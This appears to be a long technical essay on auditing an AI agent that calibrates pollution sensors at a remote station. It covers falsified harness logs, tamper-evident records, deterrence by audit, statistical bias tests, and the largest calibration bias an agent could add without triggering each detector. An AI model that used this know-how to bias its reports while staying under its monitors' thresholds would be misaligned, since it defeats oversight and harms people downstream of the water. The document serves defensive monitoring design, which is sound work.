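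Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder protects the events that reach it, but they state that it doesn't aim for completeness. An agent can do things that never reach the recorder, and it can also write a false entry and seal it correctly.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28. They also found that none of 16 widely used agent frameworks keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

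Careful reading did not help much either. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, a panel of people noticed 37 per cent of the changes. One AI model flagged 85 per cent, but it also flagged 42 per cent of the unaltered originals.

A second record, kept outside the harness, worked far better. It contained all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file it changed. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records.

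In one of their experiments, which resembles sensor tampering, the harness falsified what its model saw as well as its own record, by changing a failed test result to a pass before it reached either. The outside record of messages between the harness and the model therefore contained the same false result. The record of processes still showed that the test had failed, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, if the station's agent coats the main sensor before a comparison, the calibrator will log a reading of 8 from it and 4 from its twin. The log would be intact and every number in it correct. A separate record of what the cleaning and dosing pumps did that day might show what caused the 8.

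*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the general reason. If two histories produce identical logs, no method that reads only the log can tell them apart, however good the hashes and seals are. For example, the station's log could be the same whether the agent ran a calibration once and logged the result or ran it five times and logged only the highest result.

Zhao and colleagues also show that a claim is easier to refute than to support. For example, one proven exception refutes the claim that the agent logged every comparison it made, but supporting the claim requires an independent record that would have shown any exception. A sealed counter on the reference chamber's door could provide that record. If the counter shows 364 openings and the log contains 360 comparisons, four openings are unexplained, but this refutes the claim only if the door never opens for another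 reason, such as cleaning. Zhao and colleagues would call the case undecidable until another record settled it.

The second record needs a different owner as well as a different place. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that when a company runs its own log, others still have to trust the company, even if nobody can edit the log. The law doesn't yet require a separate owner. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for one group of uses and August 2028 for another. Zhao and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

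### What a calibration entry should contain

An event logger on a commercial scale stores the new value of a setting without the measurements behind it, so the log can show that someone changed the scale but not whether the change was right. The station's auditors need to repeat each calibration themselves, which requires much more information.

| Contents of the entry | What auditors can do with it |
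|---|---|
| Entry number, date and time | Find gaps and calibrations outside the schedule |
| Raw sensor readings, before any correction | Apply a better calibration later |
| Reference readings, with the reference's identity, age and exposure | Correct for a reference that changed |
| Old and new offset and gain | Undo the correction and measure its effect on reward |
| Rule applied, with the software version | Repeat the calculation |
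| Comparisons made but not used, with the reason | Find results that the agent discarded because they paid less |
| Water temperature and recent cleaning or dosing | Find comparisons made under unusual conditions |

Unused calibration runs are the easiest records to leave out, since an engineer might see no point in keeping bad data. Suppose five runs give offsets of 2.95, 3.06, 3.00, 2.97 and 3.02 mg/L, and the agent stores 3.06. The correction looks justified if the log contains only that run, but with all five an auditor can see that the average was 3.00 and that no rule explains the choice.

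Ocean scientists already expect to calibrate the same data more than once. Argo's *Formats description* allows several calibrations of each float profile (one set of measurements through the water) and an unlimited number of history records. Argo treats its real-time corrections as temporary and revises them later. Judging the long-term stability of a float's salinity sensor typically takes about 12 months of data.

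### Why raw readings matter most

Landsat 5, an American satellite that photographed the Earth's surface, carried its own calibration system. For years, the ground software used it to calculate each detector's gain and offset separately for every image. But the calibration system was ageing, and *A procedure for radiometric recalibration of Landsat 5 TM reflective-band data* reports that this caused errors of up to 20 per cent.

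In May 2003, when Landsat 5 had been in orbit for more than 19 years, the USGS replaced the method used to calibrate its sensor with a single model of how the gain had changed over the satellite's lifetime. Four years later it replaced that model too. According to *Revised landsat-5 thematic mapper radiometric calibration*, the new curve came from images of desert sites that hardly change and from comparisons with a younger satellite, Landsat 7. The USGS applied it to the whole archive as well as to new images. NASA put the changes at up to 15 per cent.

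Landsat 5's reference failed without anyone intending to deceive, and engineers later repaired decades of images because they had kept the original signals. They used a reference that didn't exist when the satellite took its first pictures. The station's auditors could do the same in year 30 with a fresh standard solution.

People who had only the processed images were worse off. *Radiometric recalibration procedure for landsat-5 thematic mapper data* explains that the revision did not correct images already processed, and it gives users a way to recalibrate their copies. They first have to undo the calibration that the USGS originally applied, so the accuracy of the result depends on how well they know that calibration.

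Suppose an old record at the station lists pollution of 2 mg/L. If the log shows that the stored offset was 5, the raw reading was 7, and subtracting the correct offset of 3 gives the true value of 4. Without the raw reading or the old offset, nobody can correct the 2. Even the old offset isn't enough if the software applied its floor at zero, because an estimate of 0 with a stored offset of 7 could come from any raw reading of 7 or below. The logger must therefore copy the raw reading before the software applies the floor.

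The log should also keep the sensor's raw readings from reference tests, because the reference itself can degrade. Suppose a test in year 15 added a nominal 2 mg/L of tracer and the sensor's reading rose by 1.72, so the device calculated that its gain had fallen to 0.86. In year 30, auditors measure the leftover tracer and find its strength consistent with a loss of 1 per cent a year. At that rate, the year 15 dose contained only 1.72 mg/L, so the gain was still 1. The auditors can correct every gain in the log this way if the log records how much the reading rose in each test.

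If the log contains no reference readings, the auditors can measure the offset on the day they arrive, but they have to guess how it changed over time. An offset that reached 3 mg/L after 30 years would have been 1.5 mg/L in year 15 if it grew steadily, but 0.75 mg/L if it grew with the square of time.

The readings and the calibration log are small enough that storage is not a good reason to discard either. One 16-byte reading a minute for 30 years takes about 250 megabytes, and 360 monthly log entries of a few kilobytes each add about a megabyte.

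### Keeping a log readable for 30 years

A flipped bit and a forged entry both cause a hash check to fail, so auditors may mistake decay for tampering. Suppose each copy of an entry has a 1 per cent chance of becoming unreadable within 30 years. A single copy of the log would lose between three and four of its 360 monthly entries on average. Keeping three independent copies, and requiring two to agree, would reduce the expected loss to 0.1 of an entry. The copies should be on different kinds of memory, because three chips of the same type in the same box can fail together. Write-once memory prevents the agent from changing old entries, but not from destroying the chip.

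The designers have to keep their copy of the starting key safe for just as long, because nobody can check the seals if it is lost and anyone who steals it can forge them. Schneier and Kelsey suggest a way to split a starting key among several machines so that enough of them together can recover it. A group of institutions could hold the pieces in the same way, and the key would survive the loss of one or two.

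The algorithms that protect a log can also become insecure in less than 30 years. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey named SHA-1 for hashing and DES for encryption as examples of suitable algorithms. That same year, a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days by trying one key after another. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

The attack on SHA-1 would help an agent that can influence what goes into an entry. The agent could prepare two versions with the same hash, one true and one false, and swap them later. The attack doesn't let anyone replace an arbitrary old entry, because that would require finding a match for an existing hash. Since nobody can update the station's software, the logger should hash every entry with two functions of different design, so that a forger would have to defeat both.

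### What an audit cannot undo

Even with a perfect log, auditors can correct the record but cannot remove pollution already in the river. Suppose the station handles 1,000 cubic metres of water a day, and a false offset causes it to skip treatment that would have removed 2 mg/L of pollution. It then releases an extra 2 kilograms a day, or about 22 tonnes over 30 years. The auditors can calculate that figure exactly from the raw readings.

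A late audit can therefore protect the water only if the prospect of it changes what the agent does beforehand. Schneier and Kelsey similarly argue that many security systems give courts evidence of fraud rather than preventing it directly, and rely on the threat of punishment to deter it.

Whether this works depends on how the agent values the future. Suppose it gains 1 unit of reward at the start of each year it cheats, for 30 years, and a discount factor of 0.95 makes each year's reward count for 5 per cent less than that of the year before. The total gain, valued at the start, is

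1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95²⁹ = (1 − 0.95³⁰) / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 15.7

At the end of year 30 an audit has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the cheating, and the agent then loses F units. By then, discounting has reduced each unit to 0.95³⁰, or about 0.215. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

0.8 × 0.215 × F > 15.7

The penalty must therefore exceed about 91 units, three times everything the agent gained. The result is very sensitive to the discount factor.

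| Discount factor | Value of the gain at the start | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.99 | 26.0 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 15.7 | 91 |
| 0.90 | 9.6 | 282 |

False alarms raise these figures because an honest agent risks the penalty too. If the audit wrongly flags an honest agent 10 per cent of the time, honesty reduces the risk of the penalty by only 70 percentage points, and the penalty at a discount factor of 0.95 rises to about 105.

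Making the agent lose that much is hard. At the station, a false offset can raise the reward from 6 to 10 a day, so one unit corresponds to 4 a day for a year. If the auditors permanently switched off all reward, an agent that would otherwise have earned 6 a day forever would lose 1.5 units a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is worth 30 units at the time of the audit, which is a third of what deterrence requires. The designers would have to include large negative rewards and deliver them through a channel that the agent can't alter.

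Another drawback of a fixed penalty is that once the agent has cheated for a year, continuing doesn't increase its expected penalty unless it makes detection more likely. Designers could instead penalize each year of cheating. To deter cheating in the first year alone, the penalty would have to exceed 5.8 units a year, or 175 for all 30 years.

### Agents that a late audit does not deter

No penalty can deter an agent that places no value on what happens after the audit. If the designers trained the agent to maximise reward over exactly 30 years, a loss at the end of year 30 falls outside the total it maximises. The factor of 0.215 then becomes zero, and no value of F satisfies the condition.

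A penalty decades away won't deter a short-sighted planner from making a false correction today. A station with such a planner has to rely on the ban on writing offsets, and the log serves only to repair the record.

An agent that cheats out of habit may not respond to the audit, because it has never experienced one. Designers could include simulated audits in its training and apply the penalties sooner, but the agent may learn to behave well only when an audit seems near.

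Deleted entries also make deterrence harder. If proven cheating carries a penalty of 91 units and a missing log carries none, a cheating agent will destroy the log. Applying the same penalty to a missing log would punish an honest agent that lost its log in a power failure. Zhao and colleagues argue that reporting a violation when a record is lost would be an error, because the evidence may be missing only from the record. Good redundancy eases this conflict by making innocent losses rare enough that a missing log justifies real suspicion.

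### Earlier and less predictable audits

Checks during the 30 years reduce the necessary penalty far more than a better audit at the end. Even if the final audit were certain to detect cheating, the penalty would still have to exceed 73 units. Now suppose the station sends its calibration entries home by radio every year, and auditors there have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a false correction. A penalty at the end of the year has lost only 5 per cent of its weight, so the condition for each year is

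0.95 × 0.8 × F > 1

and F has to exceed only 1.3 units. Auditors would probably detect less from radioed data than from a visit, but with a 10 per cent chance of detection, 10.5 units would still be enough. The yearly hash alone doesn't achieve this. It stops the agent from changing old entries later, but the auditors need the readings themselves to judge whether a correction was right.

If the designers can't check every year, they can audit at random. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an audit at the end of each year, and each audit has an 80 per cent chance of detecting that year's cheating. The chance of detection each year is then 8 per cent, and the penalty must exceed 1/(0.95 × 0.08), or about 13 units.

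| Audits | Penalty needed | Chance of escaping detection for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the end of year 30 | 91 | 20% |
| 10 per cent chance each year | 13 | 8% |
| Every year | 1.3 | Practically none |

The random audits would average three in 30 years. Each year's draw has to be independent of the others, because if the designers planned a single surprise visit, the agent could cheat freely once it was over. Crosby and Wallach likewise say that an auditor can check a random sample of a log's roots instead of all of them, as long as every root has some chance of being chosen.

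Random audits deter an agent that looks just a year or two ahead, but not one that values only the present. They also limit the damage from a false offset, because auditors can correct it in year 4 instead of year 30.

All these figures depend on the chance of detection. An 80 per cent chance is plausible if an agent logs an offset of 7 mg/L where the raw readings support 3, but optimistic if it logs everything truthfully and adds 0.01 mg/L to each correction. No single entry would then look wrong, and auditors would have to find the bias statistically.

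## Statistical tests for corrections that favour reward

The simplest test for bias would count how many corrections raised the agent's reward, but at the station it would wrongly flag every honest agent as biased. Fouling pushes the reading up every month, so an honest agent that corrects monthly raises its stored offset, and with it its reward, 360 times in 30 years. The test assumes that an unbiased agent's corrections are equally likely to go up or down, in which case the chance of 360 increases in a row would be 1 in 2³⁶⁰.

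The test would also clear an agent that corrected only half of a downward drift of 0.1 mg/L a year, because every correction would lower the agent's reward.

Climate scientists have had to defend honest corrections that mostly go one way. *Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization* (Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues, 2016) discusses the adjustments to temperature records from 1,218 US weather stations. These adjustments roughly doubled the warming trend of the past century and caused a political controversy, but there were good reasons for them. From about 1950, many observers moved their daily reading from the afternoon to the morning, which made the national average about 0.25 °C too cool. A switch to electronic thermometers, mostly between 1980 and 2000, lowered the average by about another 0.15 °C. Correcting either error makes the trend steeper.

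### Comparing corrections with expected drift

A useful test subtracts the expected drift from each correction first. Let cₜ be the stored offset after correction t, and dₜ the drift expected since the previous one, estimated from evidence the agent doesn't control. The residual is

rₜ = (cₜ − cₜ₋₁) − dₜ

A positive residual favours the agent. An honest agent at the station has residuals that average zero, even though every correction raises its reward. The agent that corrects only half of a downward drift has residuals of −0.05 − (−0.1), or +0.05 a year. If the agent can't steer its calibration, no action can predictably raise the estimated offset, so any lasting tendency in the residuals needs an explanation.

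A sign test counts the positive residuals. If honest errors are equally likely in either direction, the chance of K or more positive residuals out of n is

Σ C(n, j) / 2ⁿ, summed from j = K to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j residuals from n. With 360 residuals, a test that flags an honest agent at most 5 per cent of the time raises the alarm at 197 positive ones. This is close in spirit to the rule that a shop's scales must not predominantly err in its favour.

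Another test asks whether the residuals are larger where more reward is at stake. Suppose a station has several sensors, and each counts for a different share of the reward. For correction i, let sᵢ be the reward the agent gains per extra mg/L in that sensor's stored offset. The correlation is

ρ = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

where r̄ and s̄ are averages. The advantage of this test is that a constant error in the expected drift cancels. If the designers expected fouling of 0.05 mg/L a year and the true rate is 0.1, an honest agent's residuals are all too high, but they are no higher for the sensors that matter most. The designers should assign the shares by lot. If they gave the largest share to the sensor in the dirtiest water, where fouling is fastest, an honest agent could show a correlation too. An agent that over-corrects every sensor equally shows none, however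 much it gains.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, looks for a bias that begins partway through. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. In its one-sided form it keeps a running total,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from building up. With k at 0.025 mg/L and h at 0.25, an agent that starts to over-correct by 0.05 a month adds about 0.025 to the total each month and sets off the alarm after ten months or so. It doesn't matter that it may have been honest for the previous 20 years, which would dilute the bias in an overall average.

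### How long a small bias stays hidden

These tests work badly against a patient agent. Suppose the station's agent over-corrects by 0.05 mg/L a year in equal monthly steps, so its bias β is about 0.0042 a month. Assume that the auditors know the drift well enough for their monthly estimates to be right on average, but that each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. They accept a 5 per cent chance of flagging an honest agent and want an 80 per cent chance of catching this one, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. A test on the average residual then needs

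n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × σ/β]² ≈ 890

corrections. The two numbers in the inner brackets are the points of the normal distribution for 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. At one correction a month, 890 corrections take 74 years, by which time the stored offset would be 3.7 mg/L too high. The sign test throws away the size of each residual and needs about 1,400 corrections, or 117 years. Over the station's 30 years, the test on the average has a 47 per cent chance of catching the agent and the sign test 32 per cent.

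Now suppose the auditors instead measure the sensor's whole offset once, against an independent reference, with the same random error of 0.05. After T years the stored offset is 0.05T too high, so they reach the same significance and power when

0.05T = (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.05

which gives T ≈ 2.5 years. In any one month the bias is a twelfth the size of the measurement error. After 30 months it is two and a half times the size, because the bias has accumulated and the auditors have made only one measurement error. Adding up the monthly residuals wouldn't achieve this, since their errors add up as well.

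The difference is this large only if the random errors are in the auditors' checks. If every correction also added an independent error of 0.05 mg/L to the stored offset, and later corrections never removed it, an honest offset would wander by about 0.27 mg/L in 30 months, enough to hide a bias of 0.125 mg/L. A reference reading would still show how wrong the offset was, but proving that the agent had favoured itself would again take about 74 years. A calibrator that remeasures the whole offset each time avoids this problem.

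Uncertainty about the drift rate weakens tests on single corrections more than noise does, because an agent that always corrects at the top of the plausible range will pass no matter how many corrections are tested. Comparing the total correction with a reference reading doesn't require an estimate of the drift. Auditors should therefore test the total correction against reference readings, and use tests on individual corrections to notice sudden changes between those readings.

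A separate reference network also helped advance the argument over US temperatures. The US weather agency NOAA began building it in 2001, and it now has 114 rural stations, each with three calibrated thermometers. Hausfather and colleagues compared 651 pairs of old and reference stations within 100 miles of each other. They found that the adjustments had brought the old stations' trends much closer to those of their reference neighbours. The adjusted daily maximum temperatures still rose slightly too slowly, the opposite of what the critics suspected.

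That check is seriously limited, however, because the two networks overlapped properly only from 2004 to 2015, when few changes affected the whole country at once and the national averages before and after adjustment were nearly the same. It therefore tested the method on individual stations, but not the century of adjustments that had doubled the trend. A second check covers more of the disputed period. *An Intercomparison of Temperature Trends in the U.S. Historical Climatology Network* (Vose, Applequist and colleagues, 2012) compared the adjusted record for 1979 to 2008 with six reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by feeding observations into a forecasting model. The adjusted record showed warming of 0.327 °C a decade, and the reanalyses averaged 0.342 °C.

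Less data is available for checking corrections to earlier decades. Chan (2024) reports that the various adjustment methods all lower land temperatures from before the 1940s, but the resulting continental averages differ by up to 0.2 °C between 1880 and 1940. A station that installs its first good reference in year 20 would have a similar problem with its first two decades.

### Sensors that do not affect reward

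A station with no independent reference can carry comparison sensors, which the agent calibrates in the same way but which don't count towards its reward. A comparison sensor placed beside the main sensor measures the same water, so their corrected estimates should match, even if one has fouled faster than the other. If the main sensor's estimate is persistently lower, its stored offset is too high relative to the other's.

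If each estimate has an error of 0.05 mg/L, the difference between them has an error of 0.07 mg/L, so detecting the over-correction of 0.05 mg/L a year takes 3.5 years instead of 2.5. Averaging four comparison sensors shortens this to 2.8 years.

Weather services compare neighbouring stations in much the same way. *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons* (Menne and Williams, 2009) describes the algorithm behind most of the adjustments to US temperature records. The algorithm subtracts each station's record from those of its neighbours and looks for sudden shifts in the differences. When several differences shift at the same date, the station they have in common is probably the source.

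A comparison sensor reveals a biased correction only if the agent treats the two sensors differently. If the agent has learned to keep the highest of five calibration runs for every sensor it calibrates, both offsets will be too high by the same amount and the estimates will agree. An agent that cheats deliberately can also bias both sensors, since a false offset on the comparison sensor does not reduce its reward. It would have to know that someone was comparing the two, but a capable agent could guess that from the presence of a sensor with no other purpose.

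Hiding which sensor determines the reward would help against deliberate favouritism, provided that a separate calibrator with no access to the reward makes the corrections. The designers need a different safeguard against a habit of correcting all sensors in the same way.

### Planting faults in both directions

Designers can test for such a habit by adding errors of known size and checking whether the calibrator removes them evenly. Climate scientists have tested their adjustment methods this way. For *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures* (Williams, Menne and Thorne, 2012), Peter Thorne took temperatures from climate models, sampled them to match the US station network, and added errors. Claude Williams and Matthew Menne, who had developed the adjustment algorithm, knew nothing about the errors until they had run 100 versions of it with randomly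 chosen settings.

There were eight artificial records in all, and the differences between them matter as much as the secrecy:

| Planted faults | What the algorithm did to the national trend |
|---|---|
| None | Left it essentially unchanged |
| Large, in both directions equally | Gave results scattered evenly around the truth |
| Clustered in time, mostly in one direction | Moved it towards the truth in every version, usually not far enough |
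| Very many, mostly small, leaning one way | Corrected it only in part |

The record without faults tests whether a method makes corrections where none are needed, and the one-sided records test whether it can remove a network-wide bias. In one of the clustered records, the best versions of the algorithm, including the one in regular use, removed more than 95 per cent of the false trend. Williams and colleagues think the rest remained because the faults the algorithm missed tended to bias the record in the same direction as those it found. Venema (2012) reports on another blind trial, run through a European research programme, of methods for correcting monthly temperature and precipitation records.

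A calibration method that treats both kinds of fault alike can still leave a one-sided error. To judge whether a calibrator is biased, auditors at the station need to compare how it treats faults that make the water look clean with how it treats faults that make it look dirty. Removing only 80 per cent of the faults that make the water look clean is not enough to show bias.

Suppose sealed software takes recorded sensor data, adds 0.3 mg/L to some of it and subtracts 0.3 from the rest, and runs a copy of the calibrator on both. Correcting the first kind of fault raises the reward and correcting the second lowers it. A calibrator that removes all of the first and 80 per cent of the second makes corrections that differ in size by 0.06 on average. If each has a random error of 0.05, the number of faults needed in each direction for 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power is

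2 × (2.487 × 0.05/0.06)² ≈ 9

This test needs only 18 planted faults, compared with 890 corrections in the earlier test, because the faults can be much larger than the bias in any real correction and the designers know exactly how large they are. The software works on a copy, so it can run thousands of trials without any false reading reaching the pumps.

The result holds only for the kinds of fault the designers thought of. Williams and colleagues found that the pattern of faults limited the algorithm more than any other factor. Nobody knows this pattern for the real record. A calibrator could treat sudden upward and downward steps of 0.3 equally and still exaggerate slow fouling, so the software should also plant slow drifts in both directions. If the calibrator keeps learning, the software has to test the current version rather than the one from launch.

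### Bias that never sets off an alarm

The calculations so far assume that the agent ignores the tests. Control engineers usually assume the worst case, an attacker who knows how the detector works and stays just within its limits. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, calculated how much damage such an attacker can do without causing an alarm.

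They compared a detector that judges each measurement separately with a CUSUM. Both work on the squared residual, scaled by its normal variance. The first raises an alarm when this exceeds a threshold α, so the attacker can hold it at α indefinitely. Against the CUSUM, the attacker can push the running total to its threshold in one step, but from then on each squared residual can be no larger than the allowance, b. In the long run the error the attacker can cause is larger with the first detector by a factor of

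√(α/b)

With two sensors and a false-alarm rate between 1 and 10 per cent, this is between 1.5 and 2.1. In a simulation of a chemical reactor, it was 1.28. A detector with a memory is therefore better, but not by a large margin.

Neither of their limits on the error carries over to a stored offset. Murguia and Ruths assume a stable system, in which old errors fade. If a fraction f of the error survives each month and the agent adds g, the total levels off at

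g / (1 − f)

With g at 0.025 mg/L and f at 0.9, the total levels off at 0.25 mg/L. But if the stored offset is the sum of all past corrections, f is 1 and the total grows without limit. Designers can bring f below 1 by making each calibration move the stored offset partway towards a fresh reference reading.

Squaring the residuals is also a poor choice, because it discards their direction. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) studies a detector that adds up the squared residuals over a sliding window. A longer window makes the detector more sensitive to small persistent errors. With the station's σ of 0.05 and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a one-month window lets the agent over-correct by 0.098 every month, and a 120-month window by 0.055. The limit never falls below 0.05, however long the window, because a steady bias the size of the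 normal noise gives the normal sum of squares. Averaging the signed residuals over 120 months instead reduces the limit to 0.0075.

Tests that use signs or ranks catch some of what size limits miss. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, combine two of them. The first, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the last ℓ residuals by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For honest residuals the sum W should be near

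E[W] = ℓ(ℓ + 1)/4, with variance ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/24

The second test counts runs, which are unbroken stretches in which the residuals keep rising or keep falling. Among m successive differences there should be about (2m − 1)/3 runs, with variance (16m − 29)/90.

One simulated attack on a ground robot shifted the residuals slightly to one side and made them less variable. With every detector set for 5 per cent false alarms, the signed-rank test raised an alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, while two detectors based on the size of the residuals did so less than 4 per cent of the time. In another attack the residuals followed a repeating pattern, and only the runs test detected it. Falsifying a real robot's heading steered it into a forbidden area without increasing alarms from the size-based detector.

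The robot's window of 100 measurements lasted about five seconds in the simulation. At the station, 100 monthly corrections take more than eight years.

Bonczek and colleagues also worked out what an attacker can still do. It can make some residuals as large as the size limit allows and all the others very slightly negative. The negative residuals get the lowest ranks, and those ranks must add up to half the total to balance the test. If γ of the ℓ residuals are negative, their ranks add up to about γ²/2, and all the ranks add up to about ℓ²/2. So γ must be about ℓ/√2, or 71 per cent of the residuals, and the other 29 per cent can sit at the limit. With a limit of 0.098, the station's agent could gain 0.029 mg/L a month on average.

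A simpler monitor gives even less protection on its own. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) describes a cumulative sum that adds 1 when a measure is above its usual median and subtracts 1 when it is below. It needs almost no memory. With an alarm threshold of 4, untampered data set it off in 5 per cent of steps. The paper's version takes its signs from a squared distance, so the station would have to apply it to the signed residuals instead. The over-correction of 0.05 a year would then raise the alarm rate from 5 to about 6 per cent. But an agent could alternate at random between +0.1 and −0.001, gain about 0.6 mg/L a year, and keep the signs balanced. Bonczek and Bezzo therefore recommend combining the monitor with a CUSUM.

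The table applies these results to the station. It assumes that the agent can set each residual exactly and that σ is 0.05. Every test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate except the CUSUM, which uses the same k and h as earlier.

| Detector | Largest steady gain it never flags (mg/L a month) | Time to hide all 4 mg/L of pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only | No limit | No limit |
| Size of each residual | 0.098 | 3.4 years |
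| Squared residuals over 120 months | 0.055 | 6 years |
| Signed ranks, runs and size limit | 0.029 | 11.6 years |
| One-sided CUSUM | 0.025, plus 0.25 once | 12.5 years |
| Average residual over 120 months | 0.0075 | 44 years |
| Repeated reference readings of the total | None; the excess stays near 0.08 | Never |

These are worst cases, because to set a residual exactly the agent has to know the auditors' estimate of the drift, including its random error. Murguia and Ruths point out that an attacker also needs the current value of the CUSUM's running total, which the detector never transmits. If the station's sealed software hides both values from the agent, the agent has to leave a margin or risk an alarm.

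These limits can also fail if auditors watch only how often alarms occur. Tunga and colleagues note that an attacker who triggers alarms at the normal false-alarm rate can cause arbitrarily large errors. If auditors expect one alarm in 20 months and ignore it, the agent can make a correction of 1 mg/L in that month.

### False alarms when nobody can respond

A monthly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate gives an average of 18 false alarms in 30 years. Keeping the chance of any false alarm over the whole period down to 5 per cent requires a rate of about 1 in 7,000 per test. This stricter rate is practical for a reference reading. The accumulated bias must then reach 0.22 mg/L instead of 0.12 for the test to have 80 per cent power, so the over-correction of 0.05 mg/L a year goes unnoticed for 4.5 years instead of 2.5.

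For a CUSUM, the false-alarm rate is one divided by the average time to an alarm when nothing is wrong. Raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and delays the discovery of a large bias only slightly, as these approximate figures for an allowance of 0.025 show:

| Threshold h (mg/L) | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of one in 30 years | Average time to catch 0.05 a month | Average time to catch 0.05 a year |
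|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78 years | 32% | 10 months | 39 years |
| 0.40 | 1,600 years | 2% | 16 months | 500 years |

The higher threshold is clearly better at detecting sudden cheating. It is useless for detecting slow cheating, but the lower threshold was hardly any use for that either.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. On Earth an engineer would investigate, but the station's software has to act by itself. Freezing the stored offset is the obvious response, but a bad one. Suppose a false alarm freezes an honest agent's offset at 1.2 mg/L in year 12. By year 30 the true offset is 3 mg/L, so the estimate is 1.8 mg/L too high and the station wastes chemicals on pollution that isn't there. The slow over-correction that the alarm was meant to stop would have added only 0.9 mg/L over those 18 years.

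It would be better for the alarm to trigger several reference readings and for the software to store their average. This uses some reference solution but doesn't otherwise harm an honest agent, and it removes whatever a cheating agent has gained, so the software doesn't need to decide whether the agent is cheating. Designers can also accept more false alarms, as long as there is enough solution for the extra readings. If the alarm reduced the agent's reward instead, an honest agent could avoid the penalty by correcting less than it should.

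### Why a detector should stay out of training

Training an agent against a good detector, by subtracting reward whenever it raises an alarm, would remove crude tampering. But training reinforces whatever earns the most reward, which with the CUSUM above is a bias of just under 0.025 mg/L a month. The agent will find the limits in the table by trial and error, even if it doesn't know the formula. The tampering detector in REALab failed in this way once an agent trained against it.

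Training also changes what the absence of an alarm means. Suppose half of all candidate agents are biased, and a test flags 80 per cent of the biased ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones. An agent that passes is biased with a probability of

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent

If training has taught biased agents to pass as often as honest ones, the figure is 50 per cent and the designers learn nothing from the test. Building many agents and keeping those that pass has a similar but weaker effect.

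A penalty on the calibrator's real error in test tanks doesn't have this drawback, since the calibrator can reduce it only by being accurate. The drawback comes from penalising detection, so at least one test should play no part in training, selection or routine calibration. Hausfather and colleagues took this precaution with the temperature record. The standard adjustments had used the reference stations among thousands of others, so they produced a new version that excluded those stations before making their comparison. The station could do the same by reserving some of its reference readings for testing and never using them to set the offset.
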